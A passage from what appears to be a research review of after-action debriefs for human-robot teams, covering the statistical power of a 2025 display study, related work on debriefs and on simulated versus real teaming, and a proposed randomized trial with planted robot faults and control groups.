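A result that isn't significant may mean that the formats are equally good, or that the experiment was too small to detect the difference. The size of the effect on performance, *partial eta squared*, was 0.03, which means that the format accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in improvement. Suppose this were the true effect. Sample-size formulas use the related quantity

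f² = 0.03 / (1 − 0.03) = 0.031

With three groups and the usual significance limit of 0.05, an experiment needs about 9.6 / f² people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect. That comes to about 310 people, or a little over 100 for each format. With 66 people, the chance was only about one in five. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a large effect, one that accounts for about 14 percent of the variation.

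A study with 310 people might still not show that the VSI helps. If the format made no difference, chance alone would produce an average partial eta squared of 2/65, which is also 0.03. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the true effect is above zero, and if it is zero, adding participants won't reveal a benefit.

It is better to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change what a unit does. Detecting a d of 0.5 between two groups takes 64 in each. In the first meta-analysis, debriefs with and without multimedia aids differed by only 0.04, and detecting a true difference that small would take nearly 10,000 in each group. An advantage that slight would matter to a commander only if the display cost almost nothing.

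### Follow-up studies

The project behind the VSI ended in June 2024. The Automotive Research Center's project page, *After Action Reviews with a Virtual Spectator System for Improving Human-Robot Team Performance*, lists only the 2025 paper. There appears to be no later test of the display, at Michigan or elsewhere.

Other research on explaining machines has not tested whether a review improves the next mission. After-Action Review for AI helped people find flaws in a game-playing agent, but they only watched the agent. The newer replay tools have no published user trials.

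Tests of automated debriefs often measure people's opinions of the debriefs rather than later performance. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes software that reviews the work of emergency call-takers. Twenty-seven people rated its debriefs and those of human reviewers without knowing which were which. They rated the software's debriefs 83 percent higher for comprehensiveness and 60 percent higher for being easy to act on. Hiding the source was good practice, but the ratings don't show whether anyone handled the next call better.

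*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave differently in simulation, which matters for any future trial. Twenty-eight people worked with patrolling robots to protect computer servers from hackers, half in real buildings and half in a simulated copy of them. Performance, trust and awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 14 people in each, the study could have missed fairly large differences.

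However, people approached the task differently in the two settings. In the real buildings, most stayed in the monitoring room and described the robots as limited tools, such as "glorified security cameras." In the simulation, more of them patrolled and spoke of the robots as assistants. People with higher awareness performed better in the simulation, but awareness was not significantly linked to performance in the real buildings. A review that raises awareness in a simulator might therefore do little for performance in the field, so a trial should measure performance directly.

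### A better trial

A proposed experiment would use a simulator in which crews of four supervise a robotic scout. Experimenters would randomly assign each crew to one of three groups. After each practice mission, the first group would spend 30 minutes on an unrelated task, the second would discuss the mission from memory, and the third would discuss it with a replay, the robot's log and a checked explanation of its behavior.

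| Stage | What every crew does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Two missions without a review | How good each crew is to begin with |
| Practice | Four missions, each followed by its group's 30-minute session | Whether reviews speed up learning |
| First test, the next day | One mission with familiar faults and one with new faults | Immediate benefit, and whether it extends to new problems |
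| Second test, 12 weeks later | The same kinds of mission on other maps | Whether the benefit lasts |

Different crews should get the maps in different orders, so that an easy map doesn't look like an improvement. The first group, which gets no reviews, is essential. Suppose crews in all groups handle 8 of 20 faults correctly at baseline. On the first test, crews without reviews handle 12, and both groups with reviews handle 14. Practice then accounts for four of the six additional faults handled correctly and discussion for the other two, while the replay and log added nothing. Without the first group, researchers would have credited the reviews with all six.

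A fourth group could fly an extra mission instead of having a review. This would test whether the half hour is better spent on a review or on another mission, which is a more practical question for a commander.

The researchers would plant the faults themselves, so they would know the true cause of each one. The new faults should resemble the old ones in some ways but not in others.

| Type of error | Fault in the practice missions | New fault in the tests |
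|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software misses vehicles in dust | It misses vehicles in low sun |
| Decision | The robot takes a closed road that its old map marks as open | It avoids a safe bridge that its old map marks as damaged |
| Execution | The steering responds late on steep slopes | The brakes respond late on wet ground |

A crew that has learned only to watch the robot in dust will do well on familiar faults but no better than before on new ones, such as failures in low sun. Learning to ask what the robot can't see may help the crew catch those too.

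Some missions should contain no faults. Otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by never trusting the robot, and reviews that make people needlessly suspicious would look effective. The main measure could be the number of faults a crew handles correctly minus the number of times it takes over from a robot that is working properly. The researchers should choose this measure before the trial starts, and scorers should not know which group a crew was in.

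A short quiz on what the robot would do could help explain the results. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) measured how well people understood a software teammate by describing three situations and asking what it would do in each. If crews with reviews predict the robot better but perform no better, they may lack the time or the controls to use what they know. If they perform better without predicting the robot better, the review may have improved their own teamwork instead. The crews' opinions of the review are also worth recording, but only as a secondary measure.

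The number of crews matters more than the number of people, because four people who discuss a mission together don't learn independently. To detect a d of 0.5 between any two groups, the trial would need 64 crews per group. If scores on the baseline missions correlate at 0.6 with test scores, adjusting for them cuts this to 41 per group, or 123 crews in all. That is a lot of crews for an army, but Jarrett and colleagues recruited 123 teams of four for their experiment. A cheaper first trial could have one person supervise two robots, as in the VSI experiment.

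The robot's software would have to stay the same throughout, since an update could improve a crew's results even if no one had learned anything. The trial would therefore leave out half the purpose of reviewing a mixed team, which is to improve the software. A second trial could test that half by giving some crews software that developers had changed in response to the crews' findings, and other crews the old version. A few crews from each group should also repeat the test with a real vehicle, where they may decide to stay by the monitor instead of following the robot.
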